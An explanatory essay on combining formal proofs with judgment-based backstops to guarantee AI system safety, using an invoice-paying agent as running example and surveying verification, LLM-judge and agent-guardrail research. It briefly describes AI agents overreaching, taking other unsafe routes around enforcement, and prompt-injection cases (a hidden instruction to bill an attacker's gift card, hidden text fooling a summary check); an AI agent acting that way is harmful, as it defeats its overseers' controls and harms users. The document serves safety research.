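# How a judgment-based backstop changes the meaning of a verified AI safety guarantee

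## What does a verified safety guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

A verified safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a computer system obeys a precisely stated constraint. Engineers have used such proofs for aircraft controllers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic software, and some AI researchers have recently proposed them as a basis for trusting powerful AI systems. But a proof covers only the stated constraint, and many of the harms people want to prevent have no precise statement. Some designs therefore use proofs for the constraints that can be stated precisely and leave the other harms to a judge (a human, a panel or an AI model) that decides case by case whether something is acceptable. The backstop consists of this judge and the rules for when to consult it and what effect its verdict has.

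### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this line of work its name and common vocabulary. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. The world model and the safety specification are both mathematical descriptions, the first of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings and the second of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. If nobody can find a proof, a bound on the probability of failure may replace it.

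For example, engineers might build an agent that pays a company's invoices and write three formal constraints for it, each precise enough for a program to check: no transfer exceeds $10,000, each day's total stays under $50,000, and every recipient is on an approved list. Their world model only has to include a ledger of each transfer's amount, date and recipient, and a bank that executes each instruction exactly once. The verifier then checks a proof that no stream of invoices, however strange or malicious, leads the agent to break a constraint.

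Testing cannot provide this guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. But the proof about the invoice agent covers only the agent's behavior in its world model. If the real bank repeats a payment after a network timeout, the day's total can pass $50,000 even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An agent that provably meets the specification over n steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one modeling error in ten thousand payments and 5,000 payments a year, that lower bound is about 61% for the year. The proof alone doesn't support a higher figure, though the true probability may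 be much higher because a modeling error doesn't necessarily cause a violation.

Their definition also requires the world model to include all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of including too many. If the specification omits a harm, the model may therefore omit it too, and nothing in the formal apparatus will detect the omission.

A verifier is sound if everything it accepts satisfies the constraint in the model, and complete if it accepts everything that satisfies the constraint. A verifier could be sound but useless if it rejected every agent, or complete but dangerous if it accepted them all. No program can decide every interesting property of every other program, so practical verifiers usually keep soundness and give up completeness, which means that some harmless systems fail to pass. When a verifier gives an upper bound on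 the probability of failure, the bound is sound if the true probability never exceeds it. Soundness and completeness both concern the constraint as written, so a verifier can be sound even if the constraint is badly chosen.

One objection to the whole framework is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent its own uncertainty, that an AI able to execute dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second reply is the weakest, because a model can be good enough for a planner to find one route to its goal without being good enough to rule out every route to harm, as a guarantee requires.

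### What current proofs cover

Such guarantees were rare for a long time because proofs took so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Language models have sharply reduced the work required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company's model Claude wrote all the proofs in a project with the verification firm Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

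*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes what those proofs establish. The project reused fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed a library random bytes to see whether it crashes. An automated pipeline compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and combined it with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. From these it generated a theorem that the program never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and Rocq's core checked it. Where Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are the world model, the harness and its no-crash property are the specification, and Rocq's checker is the verifier.

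The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. They show that, for each entry point, the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory error or failed assertion, however the modeled operating system responds and however memory is laid out. The programs are single-threaded and run within a fixed memory limit. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing seldom covers. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove. These targets illustrate incompleteness, since a missing proof does not show whether the target has a bug or the prover simply failed.

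A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, and hardly anyone needs to read them. People have to trust a smaller set of things: that the harness and the theorem express what "correct" means, that the descriptions of the processor and Linux match real ones, and that the Rocq checker and the machine it runs on are sound.

Lim and colleagues built a small library to show how much depends on the harness. It lets a client open a stream of data, read from it in chunks and close it. The read function mistakenly caps each request at the stream's total length instead of the length that remains. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. The two lengths are equal on a first read, so the theorem is true for every input up to 64 MB. But if a client reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. Both calls are legal, and the fault appears only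 when one follows the other. Because the library is invented, the example shows that the gap can occur but not how often it does.

Lim and colleagues propose richer harnesses that generate every legal sequence of calls. They have built them for 29 libraries and released them as open challenges, because the proofs are much harder. AI agents extracted the rules of use from code and documentation and turned the ordering rules into temporal logic. The results were spot-checked and assessed by a language model, and the researchers then checked the harnesses by hand. So deciding what to prove already depends partly on fallible judgment.

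A specification can express far more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, including authentication and forward secrecy, which means that a key stolen today does not expose earlier messages. About 6.5 million lines of checked proof rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine semantics. Cryptographers spent decades working out what secrecy should mean before anyone could write those specifications, and nobody has done comparable work on what makes a payment suspicious.

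Practitioners have drawn similar conclusions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The same concern appears in work on safety cases, the structured arguments that developers offer to show that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a proof's value as evidence depend partly on how well the verified model matches the system in use.

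### How far the framework itself has come

The library and Signal proofs concern ordinary programs whose environment is a processor and, at most, an operating system. AI wrote the proofs, but they don't show that an AI system is safe. Proving that is harder, and the work is at an earlier stage. ARIA, a British government research agency, is backing a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The programme's goal is fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems, and its open funding track is for cybersecurity. These are engineered domains, where people already know much of what a world model must contain.

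In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives agents built on language models a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. The most mature technique is runtime monitoring, in which software checks actions as the agent runs, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps. Translation is another weak point, since on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of the language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were semantically correct. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

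This evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, and their main search closed in May 2026, before the library and Signal proofs appeared. Newer models may well translate requirements better, but that would not settle what to do about requirements that have no precise content to translate.

### Harms that resist precise statement

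The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the classic account of such requirements in *The Concept of Law* (1961), under the name "open texture". General words have a core of clear cases and a margin where their application is unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but no dictionary can settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two causes: lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The second cause is harder for anyone writing a specification to deal with. Enough interviewing could draw out exact preferences that people struggle to articulate, but on Hart's account some preferences do not exist until somebody confronts the case.

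Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases where people dispute whether anyone has been harmed. They discuss two ways around this. One is to use a measurable proxy for harm, but proxies that track harm in normal conditions tend to stop tracking it once a system optimizes against them. The other is to write a conservative constraint that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and forbid everything near the margin. This works where refusals cause few problems, but an invoice agent with a payment limit of zero dollars would be perfectly safe and unable to do its job.

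Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule. Lawmakers set it in advance, and an officer only has to measure a car's speed to apply it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what it required, given the weather and traffic. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but people can follow them to the letter and still defeat their purpose. Standards follow the purpose more closely, but the outcome depends on who applies them.

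A formal constraint is the purest kind of rule, while a judge applies a standard. Dalrymple and colleagues place both on a scale of specifications from 0 to 7, ranked by how much safety each approach would give if it worked. Evaluation by a pool of human judges is at level 1, and ordinary-language text interpreted by an opaque AI system is at level 2. Hand-written formal specifications for limited properties, such as the three invoice constraints, are at level 3. Level 7 is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. A proof with a backstop therefore combines level 3 specifications, where they are possible, with level 1 or 2 for whatever those specifications don't cover.

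### Five transfers of $9,900

Suppose the company set its $10,000 limit so that a manager would see any large payment before it went out. One day the agent sends five transfers of $9,900 to an approved supplier. Each is under the limit, and together they come to $49,500, which is under the daily total. All three constraints hold, as the engineers proved. The transfers are ordinary business if the supplier made five deliveries and billed each one separately. But if the supplier sent one invoice for $49,500 and the agent split it, the company has paid a large sum without the review that the limit was meant to ensure.

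The ledger is identical in both cases, so no constraint on amounts, dates and recipients can distinguish them. The engineers could allow only one transfer per supplier per day, but that would block payment for the five honest deliveries and miss a payment split over five days or among five approved companies with one owner. They could also add invoices and delivery records to the world model and use them to define splitting. That would catch more splits, but not those where the supplier agreed to write one bill as five.

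The company instead adds a judge that reviews the transfers and their supporting paperwork and decides whether they defeat the purpose of the limit. Tax legislators back their precise rules with general anti-avoidance rules for much the same reason, having long faced taxpayers skilled at this kind of splitting.

Unlike the invoice agent, most deployed systems so far pair a judge with deterministic rules, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted commands in the agent's code, rather than with a proof about a world model. Such a cap may work perfectly well, but confidence in it comes from testing and code review. Experience with these systems provides evidence about how judges perform behind fixed rules, but it doesn't establish whether the rules hold in every case.

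## What does the guarantee mean once a judge covers the rest?

A hybrid guarantee is the claim made for a system with both a proof and a judge, such as the invoice agent. It combines two claims that hold under different conditions.

### One claim for any judge, another for a reliable one

Let x be something the system proposes to do, either a single transfer or a whole day's transfers. Four statements about x, each true or false, are enough to express both claims:

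- R(x): the system carries out x.
- F(x): x satisfies the formal constraints, given the world model.
- J(x): the judge accepts x.
- H(x): x does some harm that people want prevented but no formal constraint covers. These harms make up the residue.

The formal claim is that R(x) ⇒ F(x) for every x and every possible judge J, where ⇒ means "implies". Anything that runs will satisfy the formal constraints, even if the judge is careless or corrupt. The claim assumes nothing about J, which could be a manager, a panel, an AI model or a coin toss.

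The conditional claim adds an assumption about the judge. If J(x) ⇒ ¬H(x) for every x, where ¬ means "not", then R(x) ⇒ ¬H(x) for every x. In words, if the judge never accepts anything harmful, then whatever runs is also free of residual harm. A system with this property is sound relative to its judge.

The proof takes one line: nothing runs unless the judge accepts it, and by assumption nothing the judge accepts is harmful. It is short because the assumption already contains nearly everything the proof has to show. The assumption rules out every false acceptance, in which the judge lets a harmful action through, but allows any number of false refusals, in which the judge blocks a harmless one. A judge that refused everything would therefore satisfy it.

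Both claims also depend on how the engineers connect the judge to the system. The conditional claim fails if some actions run without going to the judge. The formal claim fails if the judge can approve what the verifier has blocked, and some constraints can fail even when the judge can only block actions. Suppose a formal constraint requires the company to pay withholding tax on the same day it pays each foreign invoice. The system violates this constraint if the judge approves the invoice payment but blocks the tax payment. The three original constraints don't have this problem, because removing a transfer never raises a total or adds a recipient. For other constraints, the engineers have to prove that the system complies whatever the judge decides. Their proof should therefore treat J as an unspecified predicate, a yes-or-no function about which it assumes nothing.

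On the day of the five $9,900 transfers, F(x) is true regardless of how the bills arose, but H(x) is true only if the agent split a single invoice. A judge that finds that invoice in the paperwork will block the transfers. If the supplier has forged five delivery notes and the judge believes them, the split payment goes out, but neither the formal claim nor the conditional claim is false. The formal claim covers only amounts, dates and recipients, and the conditional claim applies only to judges that never make this mistake.

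The formal claim limits the damage without depending on anyone's judgment. Even if the judge approved everything, the agent could not pay an unapproved recipient or send more than $50,000 in a day. Losses could still approach $12.5 million over 250 working days, so the limit may not be very reassuring.

### Soundness that rests on a hypothesis

Guarantees of this form have a precedent in formal verification. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) describes a family of methods that combine deduction with learning from examples. Verification often needs something that nobody has written down, such as a model of the environment or the conditions under which a controller should switch modes. A sciductive method learns the missing piece from examples, some of which may come from a human user, and uses a deductive program to answer questions that arise during the learning.

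Learning from examples normally gives only probable conclusions. Seshia gets a firmer result by adding a structure hypothesis, an explicit assumption about the form of the missing piece. For a controller, the hypothesis might be that each switching condition is a box, meaning that every sensor reading lies between a lower and an upper limit. The hypothesis is valid if the existence of any correct controller implies the existence of a correct one with box-shaped conditions. The designer of the method must then prove that

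valid(hypothesis) ⇒ sound(method).

Without that proof, Seshia regards the method as a best-effort heuristic, though possibly a very useful one.

In a hybrid guarantee, the assumption that the judge never falsely accepts replaces the structure hypothesis. Both assumptions allow proofs that would otherwise be impossible, and both put the uncertainty in one place where people can examine it. But a structure hypothesis is a mathematical statement that can sometimes be proved, and it is trivially true if the assumed form excludes nothing. Engineers use a judge instead of a formal constraint because H(x) has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that the judge never accepts anything harmful.

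The guarantee in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) is also conditional, though a reader who knew only the title would miss this. The paper contains a theorem that an AI agent stays within its security rules on every finite run, even if the model behind it is adversarial. One of the theorem's two assumptions, "structured intent fidelity", is that what the agent does in reality matches the formal version that the system checked, with no side effects outside that formal version. According to the paper, mapping open-ended natural language to formal terms is still a research problem.

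### A judge that helps choose the constraint

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) worked out a conditional guarantee in detail and then measured how often its condition failed. Their judge is a language model that helps choose a formal constraint before anything runs, whereas the company's judge reviews actions. Both guarantees depend on their judges in the same way.

The method translates a requirement in English, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", into a formula that a program can enforce. Language models can produce several different formulas for the same sentence. The one enforced must be sufficient, which means that everything it permits meets the requirement as its author intended, even if it also forbids some things that would meet it.

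In the example, a model proposes four candidates. The two strictest require security certificates from both sides. One of them also requires a signed token that authorizes payments, and the other an approved network address. The third requires only the certificates, and the loosest accepts any valid credential. A solver, a program that decides whether one formula implies another, arranges the candidates in an entailment graph with an edge from each formula to the weaker ones it implies.

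A search then moves from the strictest formulas toward weaker ones. For an edge from formula u to a weaker formula v, the solver computes v ∧ ¬u, which describes the situations that v permits and u forbids. A language model, which Acar and Goldweber call the oracle, decides whether those extra situations still meet the requirement. If it accepts them, the search moves to v. Otherwise, the search stays at u. Suppose the service handles card payments, for which an industry standard requires proof of payment-specific authorization. Weakening "certificates and a token" to "certificates" would allow requests without that proof, so the oracle rejects the change and the search keeps the stricter formula.

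In their main safety theorem, Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is safe to enforce if the oracle is sound, meaning that it accepts only checks that are true. The search begins with a formula that permits nothing and is therefore safe. Suppose it then follows an edge from formula u to formula v, and everything u permits meets the requirement. Any situation v permits is either one that u also permits, which is already acceptable, or one of the extra situations the oracle has just approved. If the oracle was right, everything v permits is acceptable too, and the same argument applies at the next edge. They checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the candidates, because poor candidates only make the result stricter.

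The oracle can make the result unsafe only by wrongly accepting a check. If it wrongly refuses one, the search stops early at a formula that may block harmless requests but allows no violations. If it makes neither error, the search finds the loosest safe formulas that the candidates allow.

A second search, in the opposite direction, finds the strongest formulas that the requirement implies. Acar and Goldweber call the gap between the two results the ambiguity residue. It consists of the situations that the candidates show neither to satisfy the requirement nor to violate it. Unlike the residue of unformalized harms, it has an exact formula. Suppose a different service must have two independent layers of authentication. Requiring a certificate and a token on every request would be sufficient, and so would requiring a certificate and an approved address, but the requirement implies only that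 every request has a certificate. The gap therefore contains setups in which every request has a certificate, at least one lacks a token and at least one comes from an unapproved address. The engineers can then ask the requirement's author whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer would do.

### How often the condition failed

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety properties of Amazon cloud resources. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, so there was nothing to choose. For the other 20, an expert judged each method's choice against how Amazon's cloud behaved when the researchers deployed conforming and violating configurations.

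| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but possibly too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote among candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| Same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 (25%) | 6 |

Universal Self-Consistency shows a language model all the candidates and has it pick the most consistent one. Voting fails when the most common reading is too loose. For example, one property required logging for all methods of a web interface. Four of the ten candidates allowed a setup with no methods, and three required at least one method with logging. The looser formula won the vote, although a setup with no logging counts as a violation on Amazon's cloud.

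The table's last row matters most for anyone designing a backstop. There, instead of answering a narrow question about each edge, the same model judged whether each candidate formula was sufficient on its own. With this broader question, the model was unsafe in a quarter of the cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. A judge's reliability therefore depends partly on the question it is asked. The sample is small, though, so even zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

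A larger study covered 152 statements, drawn from the same properties and altered versions of them. A language model audited the graph's selections and flagged 13, which the researchers inspected by hand. Three were unsafe because the oracle had wrongly accepted a check. In two, the chosen formula allowed an encryption setting of "enabled" where the cloud service recognizes only "ENABLED", so data could travel unencrypted. The researchers did not inspect the unflagged selections, so three is a minimum. The model that wrote the candidates also served as oracle and auditor, and it could have misread a statement the same way in all three roles.

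In the other ten flagged cases, no candidate was sufficient, but the program returned one anyway because it started from the strictest candidates without first checking them with the oracle. Acar and Goldweber count these cases as abstentions, which makes 149 of the 152 selections safe, or 98%. Counting the formulas the program actually returned lowers the figure to 139, or 91%. A perfect oracle would not have prevented these ten failures, because the program broke a separate assumption that nothing goes through without the judge's acceptance.

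Acar and Goldweber also measured the oracle's soundness directly. For the 20 expert-reviewed cases, they took the expert's formula as the true meaning of the requirement and had a solver re-examine the 30 checks that the oracle had accepted. Twenty-two were correct, one was wrong, and seven remained undecided because they depended on facts that nobody had formalized, such as which server types belong to a particular family. In the wrong one, the oracle considered two functions one at a time and missed a violation in the second, though this did not affect the final choice of formula. A judge that looked at the five $9,900 transfers one at a time would miss the splitting in the same way.

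### What makes a verdict wrong?

Acar and Goldweber needed a standard other than the oracle's own verdict to call an acceptance wrong. The conditional claim also needs such a standard because it refers to H(x). People interpret that standard in three ways. On a constitutive reading, the judge's verdict defines what is safe. On an evidential reading, the verdict is fallible evidence of some fact about the action. On an idealized reading, an action is safe if the judge would accept it when fully informed.

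Constitutive language appears in the theory of AI debate, in which two AI models argue over whether a piece of work is correct and a verifier with little time decides between them. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement". They model human judgment as a black box that answers questions, and prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of answers is enough to verify work of any length. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the same kind of black box. This choice is reasonable because a theorem needs a fixed target, but the resulting guarantee doesn't protect against harms that the humans would approve.

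For the invoice agent, the constitutive reading defines H(x) as ¬J(x). The assumption J(x) ⇒ ¬H(x) then becomes J(x) ⇒ J(x), which is true of every judge. The safety claim is no longer conditional, and the company appears to have proved that everything its agent does is safe by changing a definition. If the judge accepts the forged delivery notes, the payment is safe by definition, as it would be if the supplier had bribed the judge. If an auditor finds the forgery a week later, the payment is still safe unless the judge reverses the verdict. It then becomes harmful on the day of the reversal, although nothing about the payment has changed.

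Acar and Goldweber describe a milder version of this problem, in which the oracle's answers are all correct for one reading of the requirement, but not for the reading its author intended. Their theorem still holds, but only for the reading the oracle applied. A judge can therefore be consistent while the guarantee covers something other than what its users think.

### The scorer's ruling

Hart addresses a similar confusion in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he argues against the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He imagines a game whose players first apply the scoring rule themselves, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says, because no player can overturn it. But the scoring rule still exists and the scorer has a duty to apply it, so Hart calls the scorer's rulings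 final but not infallible. If a drunk scorer recorded a run when the batsman never moved, the run would count even though the ruling was wrong.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. A player who stated the score in that game could only be predicting the next ruling, and no ruling could be right or wrong. The company's judge is this kind of scorer under the constitutive reading. Hart adds that an ordinary game survives occasional bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players keep accepting them, the players are no longer playing the same game.

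His distinction depends on the scoring rule having a core of settled meaning. At the margin, the rule does not fully determine the correct score, so the scorer has to choose. Forged delivery notes belong to the core, because anyone at the company who knew about them would object to the payment. But suppose the supplier openly asks to divide one large bill into five so that its own clerks can process it faster. The company may never have decided whether that defeats the purpose of its limit. In that case the judge's verdict helps make the policy, and the constitutive reading is partly right.

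*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on legal argument, discusses the philosopher John Searle's view that an umpire who calls "You are out" both asserts that something happened and makes it count for the game. The legal theorist D.W.P. Ruiter objected that on this view a judge who convicts an innocent person has said something true, because the conviction makes the person guilty. The paper's answer is that a verdict settles the dispute between the parties and, separately, states a position that the judge must defend with reasons. An innocent person who is convicted counts as guilty until someone overturns the verdict, but the assertion of guilt is false all along.

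When the company's judge accepts a payment, it likewise both authorizes the payment and asserts that the payment is harmless. The forged notes may leave the authorization in place, but they make the assertion false. If the word "approved" covers both in a hybrid guarantee, readers may mistake a record of authorizations for a record of harmless payments.

### Which reading can a safety claim afford?

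The evidential reading lets engineers plan for the judge's mistakes. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same example of a legal contract and also write that human judgment dictates correctness, but they add that it is prone to error. They therefore study robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. A verifier can then spot-check the answers, and in one of their protocols the number of questions it must ask grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Without robustness or some other special structure, a single wrong answer could change the result, and the verifier might have to check every answer.

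A verdict on one payment has no such robustness, because a single false acceptance is enough to cause the harm. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would help if one reviewer had misread a date, but not if every reviewer saw the same forged delivery notes.

Other recent systems also treat a model's verdict as evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes demoting a language-model reviewer "from oracle to advisor", so that a mechanical check can override the model's approval but the model can never override a mechanical rejection. That system pairs its judge with deterministic rules rather than a proof about a world model. The paper lists three failure modes for which it has no mechanical remedy, including a judge that ranks faults in the wrong order of severity. *Efficient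 and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that uses probabilities, such as the probability that a document contains personal data, to compute an upper bound on the risk that an action violates policy. The monitor blocks the action if the bound is too high, but the bound is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it.

A verdict can be evidence only if there is a fact for it to match, however, and in borderline cases under a vague standard there may be none. The idealized reading replaces that fact with J*(x), which means that the judge would accept x with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The conditional claim then becomes that if J(x) ⇒ J*(x) for every x, then R(x) ⇒ J*(x) for every x. Deceiving the judge no longer makes an action safe, because a judge who knew about the forged notes would have refused the payment. Brown-Cohen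 and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe their result as verifying, with little human judgment, what "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify. For systems without a good formal specification, Seshia similarly defines correctness by the "golden" specification that people would have in an ideal scenario.

Nobody can observe J*. An auditor with bank records and a week to work can approximate it for a few payments, but not for all. Even full information may not produce a single answer. Hart distinguishes ignorance of fact from indeterminacy of aim, and information resolves only the first. Two fully informed managers could still disagree about the supplier who openly asked for five bills, because one cares more about review and the other about speed. A company that relies on the idealized reading therefore has to specify whose judgment it idealizes.

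If the harm that a safety claim is supposed to exclude occurs, that should refute the claim. The constitutive reading fails this test because the verdict defines what harm is, so no harm can show the verdict to be wrong. That reading suits permissions, where the only question is whether someone with authority agreed. The evidential reading passes the test wherever events can show whether the verdict was right. One example is the third unsafe selection that Acar and Goldweber found. The requirement was for short programs written directly into a configuration file to use a certain setting, and it was followed by the words "(Node.js and Python only)". The oracle took those words to mean that the rule did not apply to other languages, and it accepted a formula that let programs in those languages through. Acar and Goldweber call that interpretation textually defensible. But the cloud service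 allows such programs only in Node.js and Python, so a configuration with a Java program would pass the check and then fail to deploy.

A hybrid guarantee should therefore treat the judge's verdict as evidence of a fact where there is one, and as evidence of the fully informed verdict where people have not yet decided what they want. The constitutive reading can still govern who has the authority to release a payment. Treating the verdict as evidence means that someone has to re-examine a sample of accepted payments with better information than the judge had. If the company never does this, it may never discover a false acceptance, and the judge's verdict will define safety in practice.

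## Should the judge only be able to forbid?

A company that puts a judge behind its invoice agent has to decide what happens when the judge and the verifier disagree. A veto-only judge can block what the verifier allows but cannot allow what the verifier blocks. Letting the judge do both would change what the company can claim, though it may seem reasonable when the judge is a manager who knows the suppliers and the verifier is a program that cannot read a letter.

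### Three ways to combine two verdicts

Suppose the verifier checks every transfer just before it goes out, and let V(x) mean that it accepts transfer x. The verifier is sound, so V(x) ⇒ F(x): whatever it accepts satisfies the formal constraints. As before, J(x) means that the judge accepts x, and R(x) that x goes out. The company could combine the verdicts in three ways:

- Joint approval, R(x) ⇔ V(x) ∧ J(x): a transfer goes out only if both accept it.
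- Either approval, R(x) ⇔ V(x) ∨ J(x): a transfer goes out if at least one of them accepts it.
- Override, R(x) ⇔ J(x): the judge reviews every transfer and may overrule a refusal by the verifier, which therefore only advises.

If the judge reviews only the transfers that the verifier has refused, an override rule lets a transfer go out if either the verifier or the judge approves it, because everything the verifier accepts goes out without the judge's review.

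Joint approval means the judge can only veto, so the formal claim holds whatever the judge does. If R(x) is true, then V(x) is true by the rule, and V(x) implies F(x) because the verifier is sound.

This proof fails for the other two rules, approval and override. The verifier refuses any transfer that breaks a constraint, so under either rule such a transfer goes out exactly when the judge accepts it. R(x) ⇒ F(x) therefore holds only if the judge refuses every such transfer. If the judge misses one in fifty of them, that fraction goes out, however good the verifier is.

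If approval from either the verifier or the judge is enough, the conditional claim also fails. A judge who never accepts anything harmful can no longer keep out all residual harm, because the judge cannot stop a harmful transfer that the verifier has accepted.

Two disagreements show the difference. The agent splits a $49,500 bill into five transfers. The verifier accepts them, but the judge finds the bill and refuses them. Later, a fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details and asks for $40,000. The verifier refuses the payment because the amount is over the limit and the account is not on the list, but the judge believes the email.

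| Rule | Split bill | Fraudster's request | What holds for every judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Blocked | Blocked | Whatever goes out satisfies the formal constraints |
| Either approval | Paid | Paid | Whatever the verifier accepts goes out |
| Override | Blocked | Paid | Nothing |

Either approval does worst here, but it suits systems where a wrong refusal is the greater danger, such as an emergency exit that opens if the smoke alarm sounds or a guard presses a button. Joint approval has the opposite weakness, because either of two checks can wrongly refuse a harmless transfer. Tax law usually has a similar asymmetry, in that authorities can use a general anti-avoidance rule to deny a benefit but taxpayers cannot use it to claim one.

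Software that decides who may do what already follows the same logic. *Cedar* (2024) presents a language for access rules, with a proof in Lean that a request fails if any "forbid" rule applies to it, whatever the "permit" rules allow. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI agents and to rules that depend on what has happened so far. It allows a tool call only if at least one permit rule applies, every applicable requirement is met and no forbid rule applies. It treats missing or malformed evidence as a refusal.

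In one LeanGuard example, a human judge can only veto. A tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to bill an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the exchange because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the customer's account. The rules require both, so confirmation alone would not have been enough. In tests on customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. The proof covers the program that applies the rules, not a model of the world, so the guarantee also requires accurate observations and rules that match what people meant.

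People who can permit an action often do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote 140 standing rules for an AI agent, 114 of which left the final decision until the agent was running. Under these policies, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 because users approved them when asked and 15 automatically. No verifier had refused these actions, so the experiment shows how readily people approve actions but didn't test how they would treat a proof checker's refusal.

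### A judge that can only narrow

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for general-purpose AI agents with a judge that can only veto. For each task, a language model writes a policy that defines the permitted sequences of tool calls as a regular expression (a compact notation for patterns) with added conditions on the data. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that matches what it read. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, which tracks how far the agent has got, and blocks any call the automaton does not allow next. The system relies on deterministic rules enforced by software, rather than a proof about a world model.

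Code cannot check every condition. For example, if a user asks an agent to email Alice a summary of a document, code cannot determine whether the summary is faithful. Sapien uses a language model for this check. The model receives only the document and the proposed email, and outputs yes or no. Tiffany and colleagues call such a check a semantic predicate, which can only narrow what the policy permits. If hidden text in the document causes the model to wrongly output yes, the agent can send Alice a bad summary, but it still cannot write to anyone else.

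Sapien's security evaluation comes close to testing what holds regardless of how the judge answers. The researchers assume that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every semantic predicate returns yes, then ask whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83–87%.

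Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the researchers chose attacks that misuse tools the task needs. Sapien ruled out 62–85% of attacks on a subset of 20 tasks. On the full set of 212 attacks, run with only one model, it ruled out 65%, about twice as many as the list of tools did. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as the content of a file or message. A working judge might catch some of those, but the evaluation deliberately doesn't count any that it catches.

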